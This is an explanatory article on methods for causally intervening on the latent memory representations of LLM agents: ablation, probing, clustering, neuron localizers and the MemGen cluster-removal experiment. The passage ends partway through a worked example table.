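# Causal intervention on internal memory representations in LLM agents

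## Memory inside a language model, and why researchers intervene on it

Causal intervention on internal memory representations is an experimental method for studying LLM agents. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM agent is such a model pursuing a task over several steps, acting through tools or an environment and reading the results. Some agents keep part of their memory inside the model as vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read like written notes. To study this memory, researchers remove or replace some of the vectors while the agent works, leave everything else unchanged, and record how the agent's behaviour differs.

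*From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) compares memory research on brains and on language models. Recordings in people show neurons that become active again shortly before the person reports a memory, but the recordings alone do not show what those neurons do. They might help store or retrieve the information, signal familiarity, or prepare the spoken answer. Finding out requires silencing or stimulating the neurons, which is rarely possible with any precision in humans. In a language model, a researcher can alter one chosen vector, rerun the same task and compare the results. On this view, language models are easier to experiment on than brains, but their memory is not more advanced.

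### Tokens, hidden states and attention

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A hidden state is the vector the model computes for one token position at one layer. The model uses the final hidden state to calculate a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

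Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of layer ℓ in two steps (leaving out a rescaling that does not matter here):

h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Attention (Attn) moves information between token positions, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network, transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the hidden state without overwriting anything. Each component's contribution is therefore one term in a sum, which makes it easy for an experimenter to remove.

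An attention layer computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the model compares that position's query with its own key and the keys of all earlier positions, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values using those weights, so positions with higher scores contribute more. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. Later tokens can access earlier text only through this cache.

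None of these vectors is human-readable. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Latent Space* that the individual numbers in a hidden state don't correspond straightforwardly to meanings people would recognise.

### The agent and its memory

A language model becomes an agent when someone puts it in a loop. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one turn of the loop as a_t = π(o_t, m_t, Q). Here Q is the task, o_t is what the agent observes at step t, m_t is what its memory supplies at that step, and π is the model, which produces the action a_t. The action can be a sentence, a search query, a plan or an edit to a software project. It changes the environment, the agent observes the result, and the next turn starts. The full record of a run's reasoning, actions and observations is called a trajectory.

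An intervention on memory changes m_t but not the task or the current observation. Its effects still spread to later steps, because a different action at step three leads to a different observation at step four.

An LLM agent's memory can be held in three places. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which ordinary use does not change. Storing something new there requires training or editing the model, which is expensive and can damage what it learned before. The second is written memory, text that the agent saves outside the model and reads back later, such as a list of a user's preferences or notes on a failed attempt. Anyone can open the file, correct a line and see which note preceded which decision. The third is latent memory, stored or recalled information that reaches the model as vectors rather than readable text.

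Written and latent memory overlap, because a written note also becomes hidden states and cache entries once the agent reads it back in. A person can inspect the note before then, but latent memory has no such readable stage. Hu and colleagues list several strengths of latent memory: its vectors are compact, they preserve fine detail, and their low readability protects private information. That low readability also prevents a supervisor from checking what an agent has stored.

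Hu and colleagues sort latent memory by its origin. In some systems, a trained module generates new vectors that summarise past material. Gist, for example, trains a language model to condense a long prompt into a few "gist tokens", which then replace the prompt. Other systems reuse what the model has already computed. Memorizing Transformers keeps old key-value pairs in an external store and, during later text, fetches those whose keys are nearest to the current query. Others transform existing states, usually to save space. When the cache is full, Scissorhands discards entries based on how much attention they have received.

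A memory's origin affects how researchers can study it. A reused key-value pair belongs to a known token in a known text, so they can look up where it came from. A generated vector doesn't correspond to any word, so they learn what it does by reading it indirectly or by intervening on it. Few of these examples involve agents. Most systems in the survey's table of latent memory handle long documents or question answering, and only a few, including the generator MemGen, act in an environment.

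### Why reading a vector does not show that the model uses it

The obvious way to study a vector that people cannot read is to train a probing classifier, or probe, which is a small model that takes hidden states as input and predicts a label. Suppose researchers collect the memory vectors from a thousand agent runs, note which runs succeeded, and train a probe on eight hundred of the runs. If the probe predicts the outcomes of the other two hundred well, the vectors contain information about success.

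A probe can show that a model's internal representations contain a piece of information without showing that the agent uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this limitation to the disconnect between the probe and the original model. Researchers train the probe separately, and its accuracy depends on what a good classifier could extract from the vector. The rest of the agent may extract that information poorly or not use it at all.

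*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an extreme case, a toy model that always answers "class zero" even though one of its output scores determines the correct class exactly. The information is present at the last step of the computation but never affects the answer.

Trained networks show the same gap. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies a language model that verifies factual statements in truthful and deceptive settings. The researchers split the model's internal activity into many features, then ranked them by how closely they aligned with a probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's output depended on them. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than switching off the same number of features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe, or the same number of random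 features.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses, so a failed probe does not prove that a vector is unused. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested vision transformers, which apply the same architecture to images, on counting objects. In the middle layers, exchanging the vectors at the objects' positions changed the prediction, though probes recovered little about the count there. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from these vectors with high accuracy, but exchanging them no longer changed the prediction.

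Probes remain useful for deciding where to look. To learn whether the agent depends on a vector, one has to change it.

### Intervention and the do-notation

Statisticians have a notation that distinguishes observing a variable's value from setting it. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) treats a system as a set of variables, with a function that computes each one from its causes. The expression do(X = x) means replacing the function that normally sets X with the constant x and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among the cases in which X happened to equal x, whereas E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when someone forces X to equal x in every case.

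The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives an example in which observing a behavior and forcing it lead to different predictions. On a fifth of her days, Cheryl has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days both probabilities are 0.1. Her chance of a migraine is therefore about 0.65 on days when she eats a banana and about 0.12 on days when she doesn't. If somebody makes her eat a banana, or stops her, the chance is 0.26 either way, because the deficiency causes both the eating and the migraine, and forcing the choice breaks the link between them.

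The same notation gives the effect of removing a memory. Let M be the memory vector, or group of vectors, and let Y measure success, for instance 1 if the agent completes its task and 0 if it does not. Then

effect of the ablation = E[Y | do(remove M)] − E[Y]

Ablation is the general word for removing a component's contribution while the model runs. With this Y both terms are success rates, and a negative number means that removal hurts. (Barez and colleagues subtract in the other order, so in their formulas harm comes out positive.)

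Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. It solves every easy task and fails every hard one, so its average success rate, E[Y], is 0.5. A memory module adds a vector M to the agent's input. Because easy and hard tasks are worded differently, M is always some vector v on easy tasks and −v on hard ones. However, the later layers give M no attention weight.

A probe on M predicts success perfectly: E[Y | M = v] = 1 and E[Y | M = −v] = 0. If a researcher removes M from all hundred runs, the agent still solves the fifty easy tasks and fails the other fifty. So E[Y | do(remove M)] = 0.5, and the effect of removing M is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Like the potassium deficiency, task difficulty is a common cause. It shapes the vector and determines the outcome, but the vector does not affect the outcome.

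Removing M can have zero average effect even when the agent uses M. The agent may consult M but also be able to judge the difficulty from the task text, and fall back on the text when M is missing. Or, in a hundred runs, removal may turn five successes into failures and five failures into successes, leaving the average unchanged even though M affected ten outcomes. An experimenter can easily check for the second possibility by running every task both with and without M and counting the changes in each direction. Checking for the first requires further experiments that also prevent the agent from judging the difficulty from the text.

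### Ways to change a vector

To "remove M" is to replace its value with another, as Pearl's operator requires, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Most of the experiments use one of five operations.

| Operation | What takes the place of the vector h | What changes for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing; its position in the sequence or cache goes too | It has one item fewer to attend to |
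| Zeroing | A vector of zeros | The position stays but is empty |
| Mean replacement | The average of h over many inputs | It loses what set this input apart and keeps what all inputs share |
| Swap | The vector computed for a different input | It receives the other input's content |
| Addition | h + αv, where v is a chosen direction and α its strength | It keeps the old content and gains some new |

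Deleting a memory and zeroing it affect attention differently. Suppose a query is compared with three cached entries, the memory and two others that each score 0. After deletion, the two remaining entries each receive half the attention weight. If the researcher instead sets the memory's key and value to zero, its score also becomes 0, and each of the three entries receives a third. The memory's third contributes nothing because its value is zero, so the output is two thirds of what deletion would give. Neither result is wrong, but the two methods test slightly different things, and either can put the model into an internal state unlike any that occurred in training.

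Mean replacement reduces that risk because an average is often closer to the vectors the model normally receives. It also removes less information. If the memory module always writes a general reminder, such as "check the format of the tool call", the mean preserves it, so the experiment cannot show how much the reminder matters.

Swaps test the memory vector's content more directly. If an agent working on task A receives the memory from task B and starts to act as if it were on task B, the vector carries information about the task and the model uses it. Addition is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a soft intervention, because h + αv still depends on whatever produced h. The other four interventions cut the vector off from its normal causes, as do(X = x) requires.

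A researcher can also take out one direction and leave the remainder of the vector in place. If a probe reads some property along the direction w, the formula

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

subtracts exactly the part of h that lies along w. Experimenters who then measure the change in behaviour call the procedure amnesic probing. Barez and colleagues warn that such erasure is often imperfect: traces of the property can survive elsewhere in the vector, and other information can disappear along with it.

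### Necessity, sufficiency and retraining

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it eliminates or degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it alone produces the behaviour. Barez and colleagues score necessity as one minus the ratio of performance after ablation to normal performance. If an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks normally and 45 without its memory, the effect of ablation is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 and the necessity score is 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 0.25, meaning that, on balance, a quarter of its successes depended on the memory.

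The survey gives two tests for sufficiency. The first replaces everything outside the component with neutral activity and measures how much performance remains. This makes little sense if applied literally to a memory vector, because the vector has no effect unless the rest of the model reads it. The second test suits memory better. It takes a run that lacks the relevant information, inserts the vector from a run that had it, and checks whether the behaviour appears.

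A memory can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. When an agent has the same fact in its latent memory and in its prompt, either copy is sufficient, so neither is necessary. When it needs both a remembered password and a working login tool, each is necessary but neither is sufficient. Necessity also does not show where information is stored. Salehjahromi and colleagues note that a strong causal effect may reveal an important step in a distributed process rather than the place of storage. For example, disabling the attention that reads a memory can impair behavior as much as deleting the memory.

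Machine-learning papers also often use "ablation" for a different experiment, in which developers rebuild the system without a part, train it from the start and compare the scores. Suppose an agent with latent memory solves 60 of 100 tasks, but only 40 when researchers delete the memory at run time, while an agent trained without the memory module solves 58. The first agent relies heavily on its memory, but the tasks hardly require one, since the second agent learned to do almost as well without it. Conversely, deleting the memory at run time may not lower the score, even though an agent trained without the module does worse. This would suggest that the memory helped the model learn but that the model then stopped using it.

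Only the run-time experiment matches Pearl's definition of an intervention, which keeps the rest of the model unchanged. Retraining changes every weight, so it compares two different models, which helps a developer judge whether the module was worth building. Learning what the vectors do in an existing agent requires removing them without retraining it, even though the agent never trained to work without them.

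## How groups of internal representations are found

Before removing part of an agent's memory, researchers group its vectors or coordinates so that they can remove a whole group at once. Long runs can produce hundreds of memory vectors, each with thousands of coordinates. Removing one vector or coordinate at a time would take too many runs, and most removals would have no noticeable effect.

The memory can be viewed as a table with one row per vector and one column per coordinate, which researchers often call a unit or neuron. Ablating a group of rows removes some vectors and leaves the others intact, whereas ablating a group of columns removes the same few coordinates from every vector. K-means clustering and grouping by position usually work on rows, while co-activation and contrast methods work on columns.

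### Similar vectors: K-means

K-means sorts vectors by how close together they lie. It works as follows:

1. Choose the number of clusters, K, and pick K of the vectors at random as starting centroids.
2. Assign every vector to its nearest centroid.
3. Move each centroid to the average of the vectors assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes cluster.

No round ever increases the total squared distance between the vectors and their centroids,

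J = Σ_k Σ_{x in cluster k} ‖x − μ_k‖²

where μ_k is the centroid of cluster k. The procedure always stops, though not always at the best answer. Take four vectors at the corners of a rectangle: (0, 0), (0, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 2). With K = 2 the sensible split is left against right, which gives J = 4. But if the random start picks the two left corners, each right corner joins the left corner at its own height, the centroids move to (3, 0) and (3, 2), and nothing changes after that. K-means stops with top against bottom and J = 36. Two of the six possible starting pairs end this way, so researchers usually run the algorithm many times and keep the result with the lowest J.

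Researchers can't choose the number of clusters, K, by minimising J, because the lowest possible J keeps falling as K grows and reaches zero when every vector has its own cluster. One common approach is to look for the K after which J falls only slowly. Another is to use the silhouette score. For each vector, let a be its average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) / max(a, b), which is close to 1 for a well-placed vector and negative for one closer to another cluster. Each corner of the rectangle scores 0.68 under the left-right split and −0.31 under the top-bottom split.

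K-means divides vectors into K clusters even when they have no natural groups. The silhouette score cannot directly show that there are no groups, because it requires at least two clusters. To test for this, a researcher can generate artificial vectors with the same averages and spreads but no groups, cluster them in the same way, and check whether the real vectors score clearly better.

K-means guarantees only that, when it stops, each vector is at least as close to its own centroid as to any other. Vectors in the same cluster can still have different functions. Suppose a later layer uses only the second coordinate of a memory vector, and a positive value there makes the agent retry its last step. If the memory contains (100, 1), (100, −1), (50, 1) and (50, −1), the best split with K = 2 puts the two vectors that begin with 100 in one cluster and the two that begin with 50 in the other.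 Each cluster then contains one vector that triggers a retry and one that does not. Rescaling the coordinates before clustering would change this result, but a researcher who doesn't yet know what the later layers use can't tell which scaling is right.

### Why a t-SNE picture can mislead

Papers often show clusters in a t-SNE plot, which draws high-dimensional vectors as dots on a plane. The method first turns distances into probabilities. For vector i, the probability of picking vector j as a neighbour is proportional to

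exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²)

so close vectors get high probabilities and distant ones almost none. The method sets the width σ_i separately for each vector, so that every vector has about the same effective number of neighbours. The user chooses this number, the perplexity. The method then computes similar probabilities from the distances between dots on the plane, and moves the dots until the two sets of probabilities match as closely as possible.

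Because the widths adapt, a tight group and a loose one can look equally large in the plot. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, since distant pairs barely affect the fit. At low perplexity, each vector has only a few neighbours, and the method can show apparent clusters even in random noise.

Clusters should be computed from the full vectors, with the t-SNE plot used only to display them. K-means clusters often match the islands in the plot, but this is weak confirmation of the groups because both methods start from the same distances. A more informative check is to redraw the plot at several perplexities, and again after shuffling each coordinate's values among the vectors. Shuffling breaks the relations between coordinates, so if similar islands still appear, those relations did not produce them.

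### Neurons that are active together

Neurons that repeatedly rise and fall in activity together may work together. Neuroscientists use this idea to find networks in brain scans, and *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied it to three language models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B and ChatGLM3-6B. None of them was an agent or had a latent memory module. The study treated the output coordinates of the models' MLP layers as neurons and used their activity from token to token in place of a brain scan.

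The method is independent component analysis. It treats the recorded signals X as mixtures of hidden source signals S:

X = AS

The matrix A records how strongly each source appears in each neuron. To find the sources, the algorithm first transforms the recordings so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. It then searches for combinations of them whose distributions are as far from a bell curve as possible, because a mixture of independent signals is usually closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves. Each source defines a network of the neurons whose weights for that source in A exceed a threshold. A neuron can belong to several networks, whereas K-means puts each vector in exactly one cluster.

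Liu and colleagues then masked the networks and measured performance. For GPT-2, fine-tuned on each task, they compared masking ten networks, which together contain less than 2% of the neurons, with masking 15% of the neurons at random. Scores are accuracies, except on SQuAD, which uses F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | No masking | 15% at random | Ten networks (under 2%) |
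|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (topic of a news story) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question) | 0.875 | 0.857 | 0.681 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical) | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.577 |
| QQP (are two questions equivalent) | 0.876 | 0.872 | 0.810 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |
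| MNLI (does one sentence imply another) | 0.685 | 0.688 | 0.600 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |

The effect of masking a single network varied widely. On AG News, masking one network of 36 neurons, out of 9,216 in the model, cut accuracy to 0.575, while masking another of 37 neurons left it at 0.854.

These networks clearly contain neurons that GPT-2 depends on, but it's less clear that being active together makes them important. Neurons with large outputs tend to get large weights in A, so the threshold probably favours them, and silencing them disturbs the model more than silencing average neurons would. A fairer control would silence equally active neurons from the same layers.

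The damage in the larger models was too general to reveal a specific function. With ten networks masked, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 0.844 to 0 on SST-2, and ChatGLM3-6B fell from 0.939 to 0.142. Guessing between two answers would score about 0.5, so these models were no longer giving usable answers. Liu and colleagues report that masking severely damaged the models' ability to write coherent text. The tables include the random 15% control only for GPT-2.

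The networks also recurred less often in the larger models. Liu and colleagues built ten template networks from one set of texts and looked for them in new texts, counting a match when two networks shared more than 20% of the distinct neurons in the pair. Two networks of 30 neurons each reach 20% by sharing ten. Across four types of text, there were 2,716 matches in GPT-2, 648 in Qwen2.5-3B and 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models divide their functions more finely, so ten components are too few. The counts would also fall if the method found less stable groups in larger models.

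In a follow-up, *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) extracted 64 networks from each model and compared their activity across models. The best-matching pair of networks, one from LLaMA2-7B and one from its chat version, had a rank correlation of 0.95. Because this is the highest score among 4,096 possible pairs, it shows that at least one network survived fine-tuning but doesn't show whether most did.

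### Units that respond to a contrast

Contrast methods start from a function the researcher already has in mind. Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing its response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words, a procedure they call a localizer. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, gave the same materials, 240 sentences and 240 lists of non-words, to language models. They recorded every unit at the output of every layer and scored it with

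t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activity in the two conditions, s₁² and s₂² the variances, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of examples. The units with the highest scores formed the group. In LLaMA-3-8B, which has 131,072 such units, the top 1% is about 1,310.

Across ten models, ablating as little as 0.125% of the units, chosen this way, notably lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random units had very little effect. When prompted with "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B repeated the word "fool" if its top 1% of units were ablated, but continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" if random units were ablated instead. The effect extended beyond language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that a model without these units cannot understand any task given in words.

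The method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by contrasting hard and easy arithmetic. They also looked for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three of ten models showed specialised reasoning units, and only four showed specialised theory-of-mind units.

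Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. Ablating the top 1% of units did not hurt performance significantly more than ablating random units. On a mathematics benchmark, ablating the least active units hurt performance significantly more than ablating the top ones. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the arithmetic units hurt performance more than ablating the theory-of-mind units.

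A localizer selects units that responded more strongly to one set of examples than to the other. But some units will always rank in the top 1%, even if none is involved in the ability. The theory-of-mind contrast used only ten stories of each kind, so many high scores could be due to chance. Even a reliable difference in activity may be a by-product that later layers don't use.

Researchers can rank units, such as neurons, by their estimated effect on the answer. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, used pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in its activity between the two problems by the gradient, which measures how much a small change in that neuron would shift the model's preference between the two answers. The product approximates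 how much this preference would shift if the neuron's value were replaced with its value from the other problem.

They did this for 46 tasks in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for each task while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when both tasks came from the same domain (language, formal, physical or social reasoning) and by 2.5% when they came from different domains. This is much stronger evidence of shared function than a difference in activity. However, ablating the social reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by only 7.9% within their own domain.

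The conclusion can depend on how neurons are ranked. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), Wu, Zhao and Chen looked for neurons specific to Chinese and to English. When they ranked neurons by activity times gradient, ablating the Chinese group hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models, while ablating the English group selectively hurt English in only five. When they ranked by activity alone, each group had a significant selective effect in seven of the nine models tested.

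Groups with few members in common can also share a function. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle identified which components five models needed for each of ten tasks. The sets for different grammatical tasks overlapped little. But when they disabled everything outside the set for one grammatical task, the model did better on other grammatical tasks than on tasks that required reasoning or factual knowledge.

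### Vectors grouped by position

Some memory systems store vectors in a fixed order, which provides groups without clustering. *NextMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a latent memory for LLM agents that compresses a passage into 15 vectors. An encoder produces the vectors one at a time, each depending on the earlier ones, and a decoder reconstructs the passage from them.

Training encourages the vectors to follow the order of the text. At step k, k latent vectors replace the first k 16-token blocks of the passage, and the encoder learns to produce vectors that let the decoder restore the missing words. For instance, when training adds the second vector, it also removes the second block.

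Zhang and colleagues tested whether the order held by replacing the entities in an eight-sentence paragraph, one sentence at a time, then changing them back. After each change, they measured how far the vector at each position had moved from its original value. Changes to early sentences mainly moved early vectors and changes to late sentences mainly moved late ones, so the movement followed a diagonal when plotted as a grid of changes against positions.

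Zhang and colleagues conclude that particular positions are causally responsible for storing particular parts of the text. However, their experiment changes the text and measures the effect on the memory M, or do(text), whereas an ablation changes the memory and measures the effect on behaviour, or do(M). How far a vector moves when the text changes may not indicate how much the decoder needs the information it holds. A direct test would insert the vector at one position from the altered paragraph into the original memory and check whether only the matching sentence changes in the reconstruction.

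Even a successful reconstruction would not show that an agent uses the vector. A model answered SQuAD questions with an accuracy of 0.32 when it worked directly from NextMem's vectors, and 0.76 when the decoder first turned the same vectors back into text. The vectors therefore held information that the model could not use well in latent form.

Grouping by position produces the same groups every time and requires no random start or choice of K. But it makes sense only where position has a consistent meaning. A system trained without a consistent order might spread each sentence over all its vectors.

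### Choosing on one set of data and testing on another

A group chosen because it looks important in some data will usually look less important in new data. Suppose a researcher ablates 100 groups, with 50 agent runs for each, and none of the groups has any effect. The agent succeeds half the time, so each group should show about 25 successes, but the lowest count among the 100 will typically be about 16 by chance. If the researcher reported only that group, it would seem to account for about a third of the agent's successes, but in 50 new runs it would probably have about 25.

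Selection can exaggerate measures of activity in the same way. Wu and colleagues picked the neurons that best distinguished a concept from other material, then measured the gap between the neurons' average responses to each, in units of the responses' spread. In a representative model, the gap was about 6 on the data used to pick the neurons but about 2 on new data, where several concepts did worse than meaningless pseudo-concepts.

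The remedy is to split the data before forming any groups. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues studied 67 grammatical phenomena, with 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect sentences for each. In each of seven models, they used half of the pairs to choose the top 1% of units, then set those units to zero and tested the model on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% for random units. The average drop ranged from 0.76% in DeepSeek to 20.91% in Gemma. Liu and colleagues do not state whether they found and tested their co-activation networks on separate texts.

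When K-means is used to find groups, the centroids should be computed from the selection data and then fixed, with each new vector assigned to the nearest one. Any other choice, such as the value of K or which cluster to report, also has to be based on data outside the final test. For agents, the split between selection and test data should keep whole tasks together. Vectors from the same trajectory resemble one another, so dividing a trajectory between the two sets would make the test data less independent than they appear.

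### Checking that the groups are stable

A researcher can run K-means from many random starts and compare the results. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so cluster 3 in one run may be cluster 1 in the next. The adjusted Rand index ignores the numbers and checks, for every pair of vectors, whether both runs put them together or both keep them apart. After a correction for chance, identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The two ways of splitting the rectangle's corners score −0.5. The index can also compare clusters with categories defined in advance. Han and colleagues grouped their 46 tasks by how many neurons they shared, and the groups matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

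Repeating the comparison on random subsets of the data shows whether the groups depend on a few unusual examples. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected units separately from each half of their sentences, and the two selections overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. When they randomly labelled correct sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was only 1%. This makes it unlikely that the method was picking the same few hyperactive units each time.

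Stable groups are not necessarily important. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently the same units were selected for a phenomenon and how much ablating them hurt performance. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the ablation effect is stable. For example, if removing one of four clusters causes planning failures, they can divide the vectors into six clusters instead and remove the ones that now contain the original cluster's members. If this doesn't cause planning failures, the original finding may have depended on the number of clusters chosen.

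## Removing clusters of latent memory: the MemGen experiment

In *MemGen*, Zhang, Fu and Yan (2026) report the most direct test of what latent memory does in an LLM agent. They built an agent that generates latent memories while it works, sorted these memories into four clusters, and removed one cluster at a time as the agent answered trivia questions. Removing different clusters led to different kinds of error. They concluded that MemGen had developed planning, procedural and working memory without being trained to. The experiment is a short analysis near the end of the paper, which mostly presents the system and its benchmark scores. An appendix describes the method.

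### How MemGen produces memories

MemGen has three parts. The reasoner is an existing language model whose weights stay frozen throughout. The weaver produces the latent memories, and the trigger controls when the weaver runs. Both are LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model. When the agent writes a thought or an action, the process goes like this:

1. The reasoner generates text one token at a time, computing hidden states as usual.
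2. At each comma, full stop or similar mark, the trigger converts the hidden states so far into a probability of recalling something. A random draw with that probability settles whether a recall happens.
3. If it does, the reasoner pauses. The weaver takes the hidden states as input and outputs K latent tokens, M = (m₁, …, m_K).
4. The latent tokens join the reasoner's input, and the reasoner continues the text.

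The reasoner normally draws its next token z_j from π(z_j | s, z_{<j}), where s is the task state and z_{<j} is the text of the action so far. After a recall, it draws from π(z_j | s, z_{<j}, M) instead. In the main experiments, K was 2, 4 or 8.

The weaver stores what it has learned from past trajectories in its weights and generates new vectors at each recall, rather than retrieving old records. Deleting a latent sequence therefore does not erase any past experience, and the weaver may produce a nearly identical sequence at the next full stop. The experiment can show how these sequences affect the reasoner, but not where MemGen stores learned information.

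MemGen trains the weaver first, inserting latent tokens either at every punctuation mark or at a random selection of them. One version of the weaver is trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the weaver's weights until the reasoner imitates good example trajectories. Another is trained by GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares the reward of each run with the average reward of several runs at the same task. MemGen then keeps the weaver fixed and trains the trigger to decide when to call it, with a penalty for calling it too often.

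The weaver can also take written notes as extra input. Zhang, Fu and Yan tested this with ExpeL, which saves lessons from earlier runs as text. With the small model SmolLM3-3B as the reasoner, ExpeL alone answered 46.20% of the trivia questions in the TriviaQA benchmark correctly. Passing ExpeL's notes through the weaver, with the weaver's learned memory disabled, raised this to 53.20%. Enabling the learned memory raised it to 76.40%, so most of the improvement came from what the weaver had learned in training.

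The removal experiment also uses TriviaQA as its benchmark. The agent reasons in text, sends queries to a search engine, reads the results and gives an answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for three base models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 32.10 | 10.47 | 52.18 |
| MemoryBank (written memory) | 38.14 | 43.30 | 60.56 |
| ExpeL (written memory) | 25.20 | 46.20 | 65.54 |
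| AWM (written memory) | 55.69 | 49.80 | 69.30 |
| SoftCoT (latent tokens) | 62.22 | 50.38 | 59.42 |
| Co-processor (latent tokens) | 64.78 | 53.28 | 61.42 |
| SFT of the model itself | 63.84 | 55.25 | 74.55 |
| GRPO of the model itself | 68.21 | 65.88 | 76.15 |
| MemGen, weaver trained by SFT | 65.02 | 68.13 | 77.22 |
| MemGen, weaver trained by GRPO | 73.42 | 79.30 | 80.65 |

MemGen scores far higher than the unmodified models, but much of that gain comes simply from training on the task. The SFT version scores 1.18 to 12.88 points higher than a model trained directly with SFT, and the GRPO version scores 4.50 to 13.42 points higher than one trained directly with GRPO.

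MemGen is unusually well suited to ablation because its reasoner is frozen. Removing every latent token restores the unmodified model. For the SFT version on Qwen3-8B, this would lower the score by 25.04 points. The reasoner acquired its abilities without latent memory, so it is less likely to break down when a memory is missing than a model that has always had one. Deleting only some of the sequences also resembles the weaver's training, in which latent tokens appeared at only some punctuation marks. New errors after a deletion are therefore easier to attribute to the missing memory, because they are less likely to come from an off-distribution state.

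### From sequences to clusters

To form the clusters, Zhang, Fu and Yan collected many latent sequences from MemGen's runs and reduced each one to the average of its K vectors:

m̄ = (m₁ + … + m_K) / K

They then ran K-means with four clusters on the full averaged vectors, using t-SNE only to plot them. In the plot, memories from different benchmarks occupied separate regions, with the two programming benchmarks close together, as were two of the mathematics benchmarks. Memories from a single benchmark also formed visible clumps. The paper gives no reason for choosing four clusters and reports no check of whether similar groups appear with a different number of clusters or a new random start.

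Averaging discards the order of the latent tokens and the differences between them. For example, (1, 0) followed by (0, 1) averages to (0.5, 0.5), as do the same pair in reverse and two copies of (0.5, 0.5). K-means receives the same point for all three sequences, but the reasoner can respond differently to them because attention depends on each token's key and position. The lost information matters more as the number of latent tokens, K, grows. In a separate test, MemGen's performance improved as K rose from 2 to 32, so the additional tokens apparently carry something useful.

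### The rule for removing a cluster

During a new run, the weaver produces sequences that were not part of the clustering. The experimenters therefore need a rule for which ones to remove. An obvious rule would assign each new sequence to its nearest centroid and delete those that land in the target cluster. Zhang, Fu and Yan used a different one:

1. Average the new sequence's K vectors.
2. Compare the average with all four centroids and with the embedding of every token in the model's vocabulary. (A token's embedding is the vector that represents it at the model's input.)
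3. List the ten most similar vectors.
4. If the target cluster's centroid is on the list, discard the whole sequence before it reaches the reasoner. Otherwise keep it.

The similarity measure is the cosine, a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine depends only on the vectors' directions, whereas the distances in K-means also depend on their lengths.

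In a two-dimensional example of the rule, the weaver produces the latent tokens (5, 2) and (3, 4), whose average is (4, 3). The example has only two centroids and four vocabulary tokens, and its list has three places instead of ten.

| Vector | Cosine with (4, 3) | Place |
|---|---|---|
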